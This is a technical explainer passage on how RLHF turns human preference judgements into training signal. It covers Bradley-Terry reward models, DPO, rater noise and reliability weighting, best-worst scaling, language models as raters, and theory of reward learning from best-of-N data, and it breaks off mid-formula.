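# Learning from raters' best and worst picks, and weighting raters by reliability

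## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, most often language models, on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write down as a rule, such as helpfulness, tone or harmlessness. Someone who could not write a good answer can often still tell which of two is better. RLHF therefore usually starts from preference comparisons, in which a rater (any person who judges model outputs) picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt.

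Comparisons cost money, and raters differ in how well they make them. Researchers have tried two ways to get more from the same amount of rater time. One is to show a rater a larger set of outputs and ask only for the best and the worst. The other is to estimate each rater's reliability, meaning how closely their answers match those a statistical model estimates to be correct, and to give reliable raters more weight or more of the questions. Both change a standard procedure, which is easiest to understand by following one comparison through it.

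### From one comparison to an update

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to answers from many language models, in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that as of its last update the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer, so it becomes the chosen response and the Zuma answer becomes the rejected one.

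The comparison then goes to a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Developers usually make one by taking a pretrained language model, removing the layer that predicts the next word and putting in a layer that outputs a single value. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

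P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the margin, the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. At a margin of 0, raters are equally likely to pick either answer. The probability that a rater picks the higher-scored answer is about 0.62 at a margin of 0.5 and about 0.95 at a margin of 3. The model therefore expects raters to pick the lower-scored answer sometimes, about 38 times in 100 at a margin of 0.5.

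Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and the loss for a dataset is the average over its comparisons. Suppose that an untrained reward model gives the Zuma answer 0.7 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.2. The margin is −0.5, the rater's choice had a probability of 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. The slope of the loss equals the probability that the model gave to the other outcome, 0.62, and training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down in proportion to it. If one full step of that size acted directly on the scores, they would become 0.82 and 0.08, and the rater's choice would now have a probability of 0.68. Real training makes much smaller changes, to the weights inside the model, so the scores of other answers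 to other prompts shift as well. That is the purpose of the exercise, since the reward model will have to score answers that no rater has seen. Had the margin already stood at 3, the slope would have been only 0.05 and the comparison would have left the model almost as it was.

In the last stage, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty if its outputs become too different from those of the model it started as.

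Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains the language model without a separate reward model. It starts from the same goal of high reward minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the language model as it stood before preference training. For each prompt, the best possible model for that goal gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives β times the log of the ratio between the new model's probability for the answer and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for training the language model: −log σ(β · [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen))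 − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]), where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the model in training and the reference model. With β at 0.1, a model that has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one has an implied reward margin of about 0.14.

### What the recipe takes for granted

Both losses are plain averages that weight every comparison equally, regardless of which rater made it. The recipe therefore treats all comparisons as equally worth collecting and all raters as equally reliable. Both assumptions waste rater time when the budget is fixed.

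The standard measure of how much can be learned from a comparison is its Fisher information, which is roughly how far the rater's choice narrows down the unknown parameters. For a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer, Liu and colleagues show that the Fisher information has two factors. One is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the likelier outcome. The other grows with how much the two answers differ in their features. At a reward margin of 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.235, and at a margin of 3 it is 0.045. For the same difference in features, a team therefore needs about five comparisons at a margin of 3 to learn as much as it would from one at a margin of 0.5.

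Closeness alone is no guarantee of value, however. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, reproduces a pair of ChatGPT answers so alike in content that choosing between them is close to guessing. The features hardly differ there, so the information is near zero again. A team that draws its pairs at random pays full price for the obvious pairs and for the near-duplicates. (The calculation also supposes that raters handle close calls exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, which is generous to people at the end of a shift.)

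The assumption about raters also makes the reward model underestimate how much better one answer is than another. Suppose a pair has a true margin of 3, so careful raters pick the better answer 95% of the time, but one label in five comes from somebody clicking at random. The better answer now wins 86% of the time, and a reward model fitted to those labels gives a margin of 1.8. Of 1,000 comparisons, 200 carry no information, and about 100 of those favour the worse answer. A common fix is to ask several people and take the majority. If each is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, but it costs three times as much and still gives careful and careless raters equal weight.

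*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual losses weight an accidental misclick as heavily as a deliberate judgement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a label is wrong with probability ρ, its expected loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss against the true label plus ρ times the loss against the wrong one. If errors cluster on difficult prompts, the damage is therefore concentrated there, even when the dataset's overall error rate looks low.

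The simplest change to the formula gives each rater their own factor β (unrelated to the β in DPO), so that the probability of preferring a to b becomes σ(β(r_a − r_b)). At a margin of 3, a rater with β = 1 picks the better answer 95% of the time, one with β = 0.2 does so 65% of the time, and one with β = 0 chooses at random. Liu and colleagues point out that any single number per rater has a weakness, because the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others.

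### How raters go wrong

A low β does not reveal why somebody's answers are poor, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Inattention covers fatigue, haste and misclicks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater in PRISM who scored the same answer, which merely repeated the prompt, 47 out of 100 one time and 1 another. Such errors have no consistent direction, so more labels will tend to average them out.

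Adding more raters does less to correct errors that come from a lack of expertise, because non-experts will mostly prefer the same wrong answer. A rater who knows nothing of South African politics may well prefer the short, confident, wrong answer "Jacob Zuma" to a hedged answer that is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels.

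Bias pushes judgements in one direction regardless of what the rater knows. Lambert says that length, formatting, flattery and an answer's opening words sway raters more than they should. Many raters share these biases, so a majority vote can confirm a bias as easily as correct it, and comparing raters with one another will not expose it.

Unclear instructions make even conscientious raters disagree, and the remedy is to rewrite the instructions. When asked which answer is more "helpful", one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that each rater can be consistent, so asking the same question twice will not reveal the problem.

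Some raters spam deliberately, clicking at random or in a fixed pattern to get paid without doing the work. In the statistical literature, a spammer is anyone whose answers carry no information about the items, so a rater who always picks the left-hand answer counts as one, whatever the motive.

Some instability fits none of these categories. The same team found a rater who scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which they attributed to the rater having no opinion to report. In PRISM, when the same person rated two nearly identical items, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 cases, about 20%. Their figure for PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, is 36%, but that includes pairs of prompts that differed in how harmful they were. Where the prompts meant the same thing, 29% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than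 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Raters who had passed attention checks were also inconsistent, so screening for carelessness would not have removed the problem. However, these are scores on a 100-point scale, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier. Disagreement between people is also not always a mistake, since two users can want different things from an answer.

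### How much of the data is wrong

Pan and colleagues estimated label noise in five widely used datasets by running Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions. Their estimate is the fraction of labels it flagged.

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
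| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 47.8% |

No human rechecked the flagged items, and the two large figures are hard to take literally. If nearly half the labels in SHP were wrong, they would be barely more accurate than chance. More likely, the classifier could not predict them. Pan and colleagues work with scores for single answers, while HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons, in which "chosen" only means better than the alternative. The chosen answer of a weak pair can easily be worse than the rejected answer of a strong one, and a program that looks at each answer separately may flag both. The table is decent evidence that datasets differ a great deal in how predictable their labels are, but it does not reliably show how often raters erred.

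Cao and colleagues give a range of 20% to 40% for modern preference datasets, but they cite a 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues rather than measuring it themselves. Direct measurement requires a task with a known right answer, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses one from robotics. In two datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, 60% and 55% of human preferences contradicted the task's own reward. Inattention cannot explain these rates, because pure guessing would give 50%. The raters were presumably judging something other than what the reward measures, and it would be unwise to apply these figures to text.

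### Human preference data in 2026

Most commercial preference data comes from professional raters whom specialist vendors hire and manage. Lambert describes a smaller contract of about $500,000. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the data then arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer discards much of the early batches while both sides work out what they want. Teams prefer judgements on the outputs of their current family of models, so a dataset loses value as they switch to newer models. Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never goes into a final model.

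Many rating interfaces record how much better one answer is than another, using a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers usually discard this information. In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairs labelled only as chosen and rejected.

AI feedback, in which a language model does the comparing, has taken over part of this work. Many newcomers skip human data and use AI labels or somebody else's reward model, and in mathematics or precise instruction-following a program can often check which answer is correct. The leading laboratories have not completely replaced human judgements, though outsiders do not know how far they have gone. Anthropic states in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection,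 safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and synthetic data, but does not give their proportions.

The system card describes the raters in one paragraph, which omits their number, expertise, pay rates and agreement with one another. Such omissions are common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the index had also changed its questions and added companies. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. Laboratories normally keep their instructions to raters private as well. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, in 2022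 and later took them down, but Lambert recovered a copy.

Public datasets usually don't show who gave which label either. According to Lambert, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer series is the largest recent release of human preferences. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an outside analyst typically has only the prompt, the candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. Without a record of who gave each label, nobody can work out whether a dataset's errors come from a handful of raters or from all of them.

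## Asking raters for the best and the worst of a set

A preference comparison gives one piece of information for every two outputs a rater reads. Best-worst scaling is meant to get more from the same amount of reading by having the rater pick the best and worst items in a set of three or more. "Best" and "worst" can be the two ends of any scale, such as most and least helpful, or angriest and calmest. Market researchers call the method MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling.

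Jordan Louviere, who studies how consumers choose, devised best-worst scaling in 1987 at the University of Alberta. In their handbook, *Best-Worst Scaling*, Louviere, Flynn and Marley recount that a doctoral student completed the first task and asked him how it worked, and he told her he had no idea. The first published study, by Finn and Louviere in 1992, measured how much food safety worried the public compared with other issues, and found that it worried them relatively little. Reviewers at marketing journals rejected the follow-up papers of the 1990s, and a full mathematical theory appeared only in 2005. Market research firms adopted the method because people use rating scales so differently, and by 2012 language researchers were using it to label text.

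### What two picks settle

*When is best-worst best?* (Hollis and Westbury, 2018) gives the example of a rater who sees the words "mold", "love", "soup" and "phone", and picks "love" as the most pleasant and "mold" as the least. "Love" therefore ranks above the other three, and "soup" and "phone" both rank above "mold". The two picks settle five of the six possible pairs, all except "soup" and "phone".

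The same reasoning works for a set of any size n. The best item beats the other n − 1 items, and the worst loses to the other n − 1. Adding these counts the pair of best and worst twice, so the two picks settle 2(n − 1) − 1 = 2n − 3 pairs. The set contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which grows with the square of n, so the two picks settle a smaller share of the pairs as sets get larger.

| Items in the set | Pairs in the set | Pairs settled | Share settled | Pairs settled per item read |
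|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 1.40 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 60% | 1.50 |
| 8 | 28 | 13 | 46% | 1.63 |
| 10 | 45 | 17 | 38% | 1.70 |

Reading takes up much of a rater's time, so the number of pairs settled per item read (last column) matters as much as the share of pairs settled. A single preference comparison settles one pair for two items read, or 0.5 pairs per item. A set of four raises that to 1.25, but going from four to eight adds less than 0.4, and no set size reaches 2. Most studies of text use sets of four.

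Five settled pairs are worth less than five separate comparisons, however, because they come from only two decisions. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and a hasty rater picks C as best and D as worst. That one slip puts two wrong pairs into the data, C over A and C over B. In separate comparisons the rater would have had to slip twice. (*CHEER-Ekman* (2025), a study of emotion in text, even credits a choice from four items with six comparisons, which is one too many.)

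### From picks to scores

One set gives a partial order. To get a score for each item, researchers show it in several sets with different companions and count:

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

The score runs from −1, for an item that raters always pick as worst, to 1, for an item they always pick as best. Suppose a rater judges five answers, A to E, in every possible set of four.

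| Set shown | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | D |
| A, B, C, E | A | E |
| A, B, D, E | B | E |
| A, C, D, E | A | E |
| B, C, D, E | B | D |

Each answer appears four times. A was best three times and never worst, so its score is 3/4 = 0.75. B gets 2/4 = 0.5, C gets 0, D gets −0.5 and E gets −0.75. The rater was not perfectly consistent. They preferred B to A in the third set and put D below E in the last, but the counts average this out. The first set didn't show how the rater ordered B and C, but the last set did. The worst picks are needed to separate C, D and E, which would all have scored zero with best picks alone.

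Counting works well when every item appears equally often and appears with each other item equally often, as in a balanced incomplete block design. Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013), in *An Introduction to the Application of (case 1) Best-Worst Scaling*, use this design to arrange six holiday destinations in ten sets of three, so that each destination appears five times, and twice with each of the others. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025), which collected human rankings of memes in this way to train and test a reward model, gives a rule of thumb of 3J/k to 5J/k sets per rater for J items in sets of k. For 20 items in sets of four, that is 15 to 25 sets.

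### A model of the choice

Counting makes no explicit assumption about how raters choose. The standard model, known as the maxdiff model, gives each item i a score u_i and assumes that the probability of picking b as best and w as worst is

P(b best, w worst) = exp(u_b − u_w) / Σ exp(u_i − u_j)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the set. It is as if the rater looked through all the pairs and tended to choose the one with the greatest difference. Take four answers with scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. There are twelve ordered pairs, and their terms add up to 22.9. The likeliest choice, first answer best and last answer worst, has a probability of e²/22.9, or 0.32. Picking the second answer as best and the last as worst has a probability of 0.20, and the complete reversal, last answer best and first worst, has a probability of 0.006. As in the Bradley-Terry model,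 only differences between scores matter. With just two items the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model with the margin doubled.

The model also explains why counting does so well. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed choices gives a numerator of exp(Σ u_i × (times i was best − times i was worst)), while the denominators depend only on which sets the raters saw. Marley and Louviere proved in 2005 that the picks therefore affect the model's estimated scores only through these differences, which are the same ones the counting score uses.

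Fitting the model is still better than counting when the sets are unbalanced. A good answer that always appeared beside an outstanding one might never be picked as best, so its count would be zero, the same as a mediocre answer's. The model can correct for the strength of the other answers in each set, if the sets overlap enough to connect the answers. It can also include differences between raters, which are lost in a simple count.

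In a balanced design, the choice of scoring method hardly matters. Hollis and Westbury tried five ways of scoring their data and found only marginal differences. One of the five approximates the model's scores from the counting score s, as log((1 + s)/(1 − s)). In the small table above, it would give A a score of 1.95 and B 1.10. It fails for an item that is picked as best every time, because the score is then infinite. *A formal and empirical comparison of two score measures for best–worst scaling* (2016) found that this type of formula fitted pooled data better than plain counts.

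### A direct test against rating scales

People had long claimed that best-worst scaling was more reliable than rating scales for the same effort. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) tested this claim by having raters judge how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. About half the terms were single words, and the rest were short phrases with a negator ("no", "never"), a modal verb ("might", "should") or an adverb of degree ("very", "fairly").

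In the rating arm, 20 people scored each term from −4 to 4, and the average became its score. In the best-worst arm, the researchers drew twice as many random sets of four as there were terms, so that each term appeared in eight sets, and ten people judged each set. Counting each choice of a best and a worst as one judgement, each arm had 20 judgements per term, or about 64,000 in total. All raters were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than 70% of the check questions right.

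Nobody knows the true positivity of a phrase, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured how well the results repeat. They randomly split each arm's judgements into halves, scored the terms separately from each half, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the correlations to get the split-half reliability, which would be 1 if the two rankings always matched.

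| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a modal verb | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negator | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The overall gap between best-worst scaling and ratings is small but statistically significant with ten judgements per term in each half, and much larger with five or fewer, which is as many as most labelling projects can afford. Best-worst scaling needed only three judgements per term to reach the 0.95 that ratings reached with ten. Getting extra judgements from new sets worked about as well as getting them from more raters on the same sets.

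The gap also widens for harder items. The rating scale nearly failed on phrases such as "nothing wrong". That group has only 83 phrases, and their scores probably lie close together, which always makes rankings less stable, but best-worst scaling ranked the same phrases far more consistently. Part of the problem was that individual raters were inconsistent. When the same people rated 180 terms twice, the second rating differed from the first 37% of the time, by 1.27 points on average, and the inconsistency grew with the time between the two ratings.

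A highly reliable score can still be wrong, because the two halves will also agree on any bias the raters share. Hollis and Westbury had an outside check for scores of single words. Psychologists have measured how quickly people recognise words, and scores for properties such as pleasantness should help predict those times. Best-worst scores usually predicted them better than ratings did, with less data. We have no comparable check for the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer.

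### When a slider is good enough

A best-worst choice takes more work than a rating, because the rater has to read four items and make two decisions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the two methods at equal numbers of judgements and did not account for this difference in effort. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which best-worst choices took about 4.5 times as long as putting items into categories. At that rate, three best-worst choices would take longer than the ten ratings they replace. The ratio must depend on the material, though. Hollis and Westbury's online raters judged 20 sets of single words in about a minute, or three seconds per set.

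Han and colleagues wanted to rank thousands of items, and began with an iterated form of best-worst scaling modelled on Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm. It starts with all the items in one bucket. A rater picks the best and worst of four random items, and these two become reference points. Raters then see both references alongside two new items at a time, and again pick the best and worst. Their picks place each new item above, between or below the references, which divides the bucket into three. The procedure repeats inside each new bucket, so k rounds produce 3^k ordered buckets.

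Han and colleagues ran three rounds on Amazon product reviews, which gave 27 buckets. The order of the buckets broadly followed the star ratings the reviewers had given. Each round puts every item in front of a rater again, so k rounds cost k times as much as one. Han and colleagues judged this too expensive for large collections and used the result as a benchmark for cheaper methods.

They tried a seven-point scale, a slider and a blank line to click on. Each had two versions, one with a single question covering the whole range and one with separate scales for positive and negative feelings. Ten people rated each of 100 reviews in all six formats. With only one rating per review, sliders came closest to the best-worst ranking, and the single-question slider was also the fastest format. The single-question slider and the single-question seven-point scale both correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers'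 own star ratings. The researchers concluded that people with large collections can comfortably use direct ratings.

That conclusion is well supported for product reviews, which vary widely in sentiment and usually make the writer's feelings plain. It is less well supported for the outputs that matter in RLHF. Han and colleagues also collected slider ratings for conversational replies, most of them written by chatbots, and the raters' scores correlated with each other at only about 0.3. They did not try best-worst choices on these replies. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's results suggest that ratings do worst on hard, closely matched items, so comparing the two methods on such replies would be especially useful.

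### Language models as the raters

Using a language model to make the choices removes rater fatigue and much of the cost. In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to judge how strongly about 7,100 tweets expressed joy, anger, fear or sadness. The model's best-worst scores had an average correlation of 0.78 with existing best-worst scores from people. Its direct ratings reached 0.62 with the best wording of the scale, and 0.66 when it rated four tweets in one prompt, so seeing several tweets together explains only a small part of best-worst scaling's advantage. Pairwise comparisons reached 0.77 on a subset of 200 tweets per emotion, but used about six times as many judgements.

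The team also trained a small language model on each set of labels and tested its predictions on new tweets. The correlation was 0.78 when the model was trained on human labels, 0.74 with GPT-3.5's best-worst labels, and at most 0.67 with GPT-3.5's direct ratings. Using six times as many best-worst sets raised the correlation only from 0.74 to 0.75.

Part of the advantage came from matching formats, since the human scores for the tweets were also best-worst scores. Bagdon and colleagues then tested 1,250 news headlines that people had scored from 0 to 100, and had GPT-3.5 judge all six emotions at once, as the people had. Direct ratings did better than best-worst scores on the headlines, by 0.73 to 0.69. Most headlines express little emotion, so the human ratings were mostly near the bottom of the scale, while the best-worst scores spread out around the middle. The quality of the model mattered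 more than the format. On the tweets, GPT-3's best-worst scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, while those of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, had a correlation of only 0.52.

*Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (Haider, Perschl and Rehbein, 2025) later compared models' picks with people's. It used notes in which Bavarian foresters of 1845 described how common various animals were. Three models judged 2,000 sets of four notes, and seven people judged some of the same sets. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For best and worst picks together, people agreed with one another at 0.43 on average. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with them at 0.43, GPT-4 at 0.41 and the much smaller Ministral-8B at 0.32. The two larger models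 therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, although 0.43 is only moderate agreement.

All of these models are old by 2026 standards. More recent work bears less directly on best-worst choices, but it does show that direct scores from language models remain fragile. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports that altering one feature of a rating scale, such as its number of points, moved models' scores by about 0.10 on a common scale and put about 20% of texts in a different category. Giving the models a detailed rubric did not help. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model used only about 20 distinct scores, which left many outputs tied. Asking it to compare two outputs directly broke most ties, but comparison can also amplify a model's biases, according to the paper. Some new work still uses human judgments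 as the reference. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) uses 718 human best-worst choices to test how well language models judge the intensity of praise.

### Where the method stops working

Most of this evidence concerns words, tweets and notes of a few words, which a rater can take in at a glance. Four chatbot answers of 400 words each come to 1,600 words, and a rater who has reached the fourth may only half remember the first. Smaller sets should help. When Louviere and colleagues had 529 academics judge the quality of more than 70 marketing journals, they used sets of three, partly to make the choice easier. Three is also the largest set size at which picking the best and the worst determines the order of every pair.

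Larger sets leave the middle items unordered. Overlapping sets can order them, as they did for B and C in the small table, but if raters are very consistent, a middling item may never be picked as best or worst and so score zero like every other middling item. Removing the best and worst items and asking again about the rest solves this. In a set of four, one extra question completes the ranking, though someone who only wants to separate good items from bad ones doesn't need it.

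Scores are also relative to the items shown. Louviere's handbook points out that the best item in a set need not be acceptable. For example, a set of four dangerous answers still has a best one. *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*, a paper from Sawtooth Software, which sells software for these surveys, recommends an "anchored" version when the absolute level matters. This version ties the scores to a threshold, such as whether the person would buy the product.

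This restriction is tighter in RLHF than in a survey. Each prompt has its own set of model outputs, and a rater may see that set only once. The counting score is then 1 for the best output, −1 for the worst and 0 for the rest. No output appears under two prompts, so none can link the prompts' scales. Any finer or more general scale has to come from the reward model trained on the picks.

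## What a reward model learns from the best and worst of N outputs

When a person or a model picks the best of a set of outputs, developers often turn the set into a single training pair. For each prompt, they draw N outputs (the candidate set) from a language model's probability distribution over possible outputs (the base distribution). The output picked as best becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is a random one of the other N − 1 outputs in a best-versus-random pair, and the worst output of the set in a best-versus-worst pair. When N = 2, both are ordinary preference comparisons.

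*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes what a reward model learns from pairs made up of the best and worst of N outputs. A larger N usually yields a better best output, but it also changes which outputs get compared with which, so the quality of the best output doesn't alone determine how good the data is. The analysis assumes that every output has a hidden true score, that no two outputs tie, and that whoever picks never makes a mistake.

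### The chance of being best

Take one output, y. Let F be the probability that a random draw from the base distribution scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. For y to be the best of the set, all N draws must score no higher than y, and at least one of them must be y itself. The first condition holds with probability F^N. That includes the sets in which every draw scores strictly lower, which have probability (F⁻)^N, so

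P_best(y) = F^N − (F⁻)^N

The same reasoning from the other end gives the probability of being the worst, P_worst(y) = (1 − F⁻)^N − (1 − F)^N.

Suppose a model can give only five answers to a prompt, ranked from A (the best) to E (the worst), each with probability 0.2. For A, F is 1 and F⁻ is 0.8, so the best of N = 2 draws is A with probability 1² − 0.8² = 0.36. E is the best only if both draws are E, which has probability 0.2² = 0.04. At N = 4, the probabilities are 0.59 for A and 0.0016 for E.

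### From pairs to rewards

The mathematics is simplest when the rejected response is drawn separately from the base distribution rather than taken from the candidate set. Pukdee and colleagues call this version, which nobody uses in practice, best-versus-independent.

At N = 2, the pair with A chosen and E rejected then has probability 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072. The reverse pair, which occurs when the set contains only E and the separate draw is A, has probability 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008. A is therefore chosen in nine out of ten pairs of A and E. To match this, a Bradley-Terry reward model must score A higher than E by log 9, or about 2.2.

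For any two outputs y and z, the odds that y is the chosen one are P_best(y) × P_base(z) divided by P_best(z) × P_base(y). The logarithm of these odds is the margin, and it splits into one term for y and one for z. The learned reward is therefore

r(y) = log(P_best(y) / P_base(y)) + a constant for the prompt

which is the log ratio of the chosen to the rejected distribution. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a second, separate set, P_worst replaces P_base. The table gives the rewards for the five answers, with E set to zero.

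| Answer | Against a random draw, N = 2 | Against a random draw, N = 4 | Against a separate worst, N = 2 | Against a separate worst, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 5.91 | 4.39 | 11.82 |
| B | 1.95 | 5.16 | 3.04 | 8.37 |
| C | 1.61 | 4.17 | 2.20 | 5.91 |
| D | 1.10 | 2.71 | 1.35 | 3.45 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order is right in every column, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that it always will be. Dividing F^N − (F⁻)^N by the output's own probability, F − F⁻, gives a sum of products of F and F⁻, all with plus signs. F and F⁻ both rise with the true score, so the sum does too.

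The gaps between rewards do not show how much better one output is than another, because the formula uses only the order of the true scores. The rewards would be the same whether A was slightly or vastly better than B. Against a random draw at N = 2, D is 1.10 above E, while A is only 0.25 above B. Against a separate worst, the scale is symmetrical, with the widest steps at the two ends. Raising N from 2 to 4 also makes the full range of rewards 2.7 times as wide in both versions, although the outputs are the same. In reinforcement learning, a wider range has the same effect as a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, unless the developer rescales the rewards.

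### When both responses come from one set

In real datasets the chosen and rejected responses come from the same candidate set, and the chosen one is always better. A now beats E whenever the two are paired, and B always beats C. The upsets that determined the size of each margin in the independent version no longer occur. Without them, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so no finite margin is best. In practice something limits a reward model's scores, and the result depends on that limit and on how often each pair occurs.

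*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly when the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. Picking both from the same N outputs breaks that condition, but this matters less as N grows, because the rejected response would rarely beat the chosen one even if the two were drawn independently. Each of N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so a fresh draw beats the best of N with probability at most 1/(N + 1), which is 1/3 at N = 2 and 1/17 at N = 16.

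Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned margins also converge to the independent version's margins as N grows, if the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits. The average squared difference between the two is at most c/(N − 1) for best-versus-random pairs, where c is a constant, and at most c × ρ^N for best-versus-worst pairs, where ρ is below 1.

These guarantees are weak for sets of practical size. In the five-answer example at N = 4, the proof's constant is so large that the upper bound exceeds any difference the scores could produce. The rate is faster for best-versus-worst pairs because a large set almost certainly includes the very best and the very worst possible output. In the proof, ρ is one minus the probability of whichever of the two is rarer, so ρ^N is the chance that N draws all miss it. With five equally likely answers, ρ is 0.8 and ρ^16 is 0.03. A language model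 can produce so many different long answers that ρ^16 is practically 1. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the theory describes real datasets.

### Wider margins, fewer comparisons in the middle

In the best-versus-independent version, the margin between two outputs y and z grows by about log(F(y)/F(z)) for each extra candidate, which is 1.6 for A and E. Wide margins help because a reward model trained on a limited number of pairs gets every margin slightly wrong, and an error changes the order only if it is larger than the margin. An error of 0.5 is enough to swap A with B, or B with C, at N = 2, but it would not swap any neighbouring pair in the example at N = 4.

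A larger N also concentrates the data on fewer comparisons. For the five answers, the pairs in the two practical versions break down as follows.

| N | Best-versus-random: A is chosen | Best-versus-random: C against D | Best-versus-worst: A against E | Best-versus-worst: C against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 61% | 4.8% | 31% | 2.3% |
| 16 | 97% | 0.01% | 94% | less than 0.0001% |

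At N = 16, only about one best-versus-random pair in 8,500 compares C with D, so a dataset of 2,000 pairs would probably contain none. A beats both C and D every time, so comparisons with A don't show which of the two is better. The reward model has to infer that from whatever it has learned about similar outputs under other prompts.

Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity called connectivity. For any two different reward models, they divide the average squared difference between the models' margins on the training pairs by the same average on the pairs that matter in use. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio takes across all choices of the two models. If two models can agree on every training pair and still disagree on the pairs that matter, connectivity is zero, and more data of the same kind will never distinguish them.

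As N grows, the comparisons in the best-versus-independent version approach a star, with the best output in the centre compared to each of the others. When the rejected response is the worst of a separate set, they approach a single line between the best output and the worst. For the five answers, the star has half the connectivity of a dataset that covers all pairs equally, whereas the single line has a connectivity of zero. Pukdee and colleagues describe connectivity in the best-versus-independent version as exponentially small in N, but the upper bound they prove includes a term that does not shrink with N, which is consistent with the star's nonzero connectivity.

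They combine both effects in a lower bound on accuracy, meaning the share of test pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. The bound subtracts an error term that is proportional to

(a term that shrinks as the number of pairs grows) / (N² × connectivity)

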